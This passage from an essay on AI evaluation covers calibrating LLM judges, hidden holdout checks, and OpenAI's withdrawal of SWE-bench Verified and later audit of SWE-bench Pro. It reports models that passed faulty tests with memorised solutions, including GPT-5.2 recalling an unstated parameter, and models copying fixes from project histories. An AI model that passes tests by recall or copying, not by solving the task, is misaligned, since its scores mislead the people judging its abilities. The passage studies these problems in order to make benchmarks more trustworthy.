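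Husain and Shankar advise reading some of the disagreements between the judge and the human labels by hand before letting a program revise the judge's prompt. This is because the judge may lack a document it needs or the labels may be wrong, and a new prompt won't fix either problem. After any change, the team has to test the judge again on fresh labelled outputs.

When a gap has no quick fix, evaluators can publish a corrected score. It should appear beside the raw score, with its margin of error and the version of the system whose outputs people read. This is honest and takes fairly little work, but it corrects only the average. If the team also uses the judge to choose among drafts, subtracting 16 points from every draft's score doesn't change which draft ranks first, so the customer receives the same one as before.

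A hidden check is more useful when a judge guides optimisation. The team sets aside some tasks or human readings that nobody uses for training or for choosing between versions, and looks at them only to see whether the visible score is still reliable. In Zhou's experiment, the official solutions served as the hidden check.

Zhou's results showed that a second judge is a poor hidden check. Any hidden check also becomes less reliable with use, because each time a team changes its system in response to a result, some information about the hidden tasks gets into the system. After enough rounds, the team is optimising for those tasks too. Husain and Shankar therefore reserve the final test set for the end, and call for a new one if the results lead to further work on the judge.

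### Withdrawing a benchmark

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark whose passing solutions METR's maintainers often rejected, in 2024 because many tests in the original SWE-bench failed good code. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 software problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound, but this repair was not enough.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every fault they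 reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a detail that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | The tests import a function by a name that a programmer would have to guess |
| Tests check for additional functions | 18.8% | The description covers one bug, and the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

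The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those 82 from the description alone, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best model was already at 80.9%, so the tests may have contributed to the slow progress as much as the models did.

Some models had apparently passed the faulty tests because they had memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software.

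To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model did so when given only a problem's identification number. A judge rated how much each answer revealed, and people reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published. This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result.

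This combination of problems explains why OpenAI withdrew the benchmark instead of repairing it again. Engineers could have rewritten 82 sets of tests, but the benchmark still wouldn't have fairly tested models that had memorised the solutions. Making the tests less strict also wouldn't have fixed the opposite error, which METR found when maintainers rejected code that had passed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and other evaluators were also moving to it. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its dashboard would track the benchmark, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

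The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI then withdrew its endorsement of the benchmark. The article attributes the faults to how the tasks were taken from real software projects, which left some too strict, too vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

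SWE-bench Pro thus had both of the faults that had undermined SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's February post reports checking Pro for memorised solutions and finding fewer and milder cases, but it doesn't report a review of Pro's tests like the one OpenAI had just done on Verified. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a random sample of just 50 would contain about 15 broken ones, so having engineers read even that many would probably have revealed the problem.

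OpenAI has an interest in these decisions because its models compete on the benchmarks it audits. Its audit of SWE-bench Verified began with problems that its own model had failed, where a developer would most like to find faulty tests. But it published worked examples that anyone can compare with the original code, and it included its own model in its evidence of memorisation.

In February, OpenAI had also called for more tests that experts write privately, like those in GDPval, where trained reviewers grade the whole piece of work, though it admits this takes a lot of resources. Private tasks are less likely to end up in training data, but they are harder for outsiders to inspect. METR was able to recruit maintainers to review SWE-bench solutions because the problems and tests were public. Independent readers can check scores on a private benchmark only if its owner gives them access to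 the tasks and outputs.
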